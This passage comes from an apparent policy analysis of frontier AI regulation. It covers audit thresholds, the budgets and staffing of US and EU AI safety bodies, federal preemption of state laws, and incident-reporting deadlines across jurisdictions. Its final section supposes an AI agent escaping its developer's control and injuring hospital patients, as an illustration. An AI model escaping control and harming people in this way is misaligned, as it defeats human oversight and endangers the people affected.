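
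Each of these duties also needs a workable threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises governments to allow for changes to what the threshold measures, as well as to the number it is set at. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an audit threshold that covers too many companies too soon could encourage auditors to churn out poor work.

### What regulators have to work with

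A regulator needs staff who can challenge a developer's experts, access to models and records, and enough money to keep both. The American centre, CAISSI, has little of any of these. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings. A company that barely reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend more than 300 times CAISSI's budget on AI each year.

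Congress may raise the budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts.

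If an experienced evaluator costs $400,000 a year with equipment and overheads, $10 million pays for 25 people and $100 million for 250. Khan expects salaries to limit testing more than computing power does, since testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Most people with the right skills have worked at the companies they would be testing, so a larger centre would also need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

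The EU has more people and much stronger legal powers. Its AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules and reports that about 40 more posts are expected in 2027.

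That would bring the two units to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain wants strict enforcement, so its estimate may be too high. But the November open letter to EU leaders, which it helped write, makes a point that is hard to dispute: the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. As Uuk summarises it, the letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

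### Who should hold the tools in the United States?

Congress could replace state AI laws with one national rule, set a federal minimum that states may exceed, or leave the states to experiment. The dispute over these options is partly about cost and partly about who would have weaker protection.

The White House wants one light national rule, arguing that differing state laws slow American companies in their race with China. According to CSIS, President Trump in December 2025 ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states had kept legislating.

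The order itself can't cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the position of EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal attempt to do so since the order. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president can't make federal law alone, and an agency can make it only with power Congress has given it. The decision to override state AI laws therefore rests mainly with Congress.

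Obernolte and Trahan tried a compromise before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Their June draft combined federal safety rules with a three-year block on many state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte has long argued that dozens of different state laws would be hardest on start-ups, which can't afford as many lawyers as their large rivals. A time limit would let states act again if the federal rules proved too weak. But three years is long enough for the largest training runs to use 125 times as much compute, if training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

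Critics want federal law to set a minimum. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other groups asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. They warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

In support of state experiments, CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed while moderate ones passed, which gave Congress tested models to copy. The objection that state laws create a patchwork of rules is also weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because start-ups below the thresholds have no duties under them and New York rewrote its act to resemble California's.

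The federal government has advantages that no state can match, including classified intelligence and control over exports. These are a good reason to pass a federal law, but not to cancel state laws before the federal one works. Khan warns that if Congress blocks state laws first, companies could spend years under neither state nor federal law. Congress could avoid this by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement is in operation. For example, California's rule on incident reports would lapse the day the Commerce Department began accepting them.

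Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Uuk notes, and any bill that hasn't passed by early January must start again in the new Congress.

### The same duty in several countries

Even with a single American rule, developers would have overlapping duties abroad. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control in 2027 and injures hospital patients in New York, Los Angeles and Paris. Once the danger has passed, the developer has 72 hours to report to New York and up to 15 days to report to California and the EU's AI Office. California requires a short statement, while the EU requires the chain of events and the causes. The same few engineers would have to supply the facts for all three reports while still responding to the incident.

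Governments could agree on one reporting form and the shortest useful deadline without agreeing on how strict their laws should be. SB 53 already does something similar within the United States by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. Recognising another country's audits is riskier, since developers would look for the most lenient auditor. Khan adds that the industry can influence a single set of shared standards more easily than several sets.

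CSIS compared nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and found that all of them call for a safety plan, some form of publication, risk assessment and safeguards, so they already have a fair amount in common. Agreement on an international body to monitor AI safety is further off. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU has backed a proposal for one, led by Finland and Norway with 20 other signatories. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, opposes international regulation.
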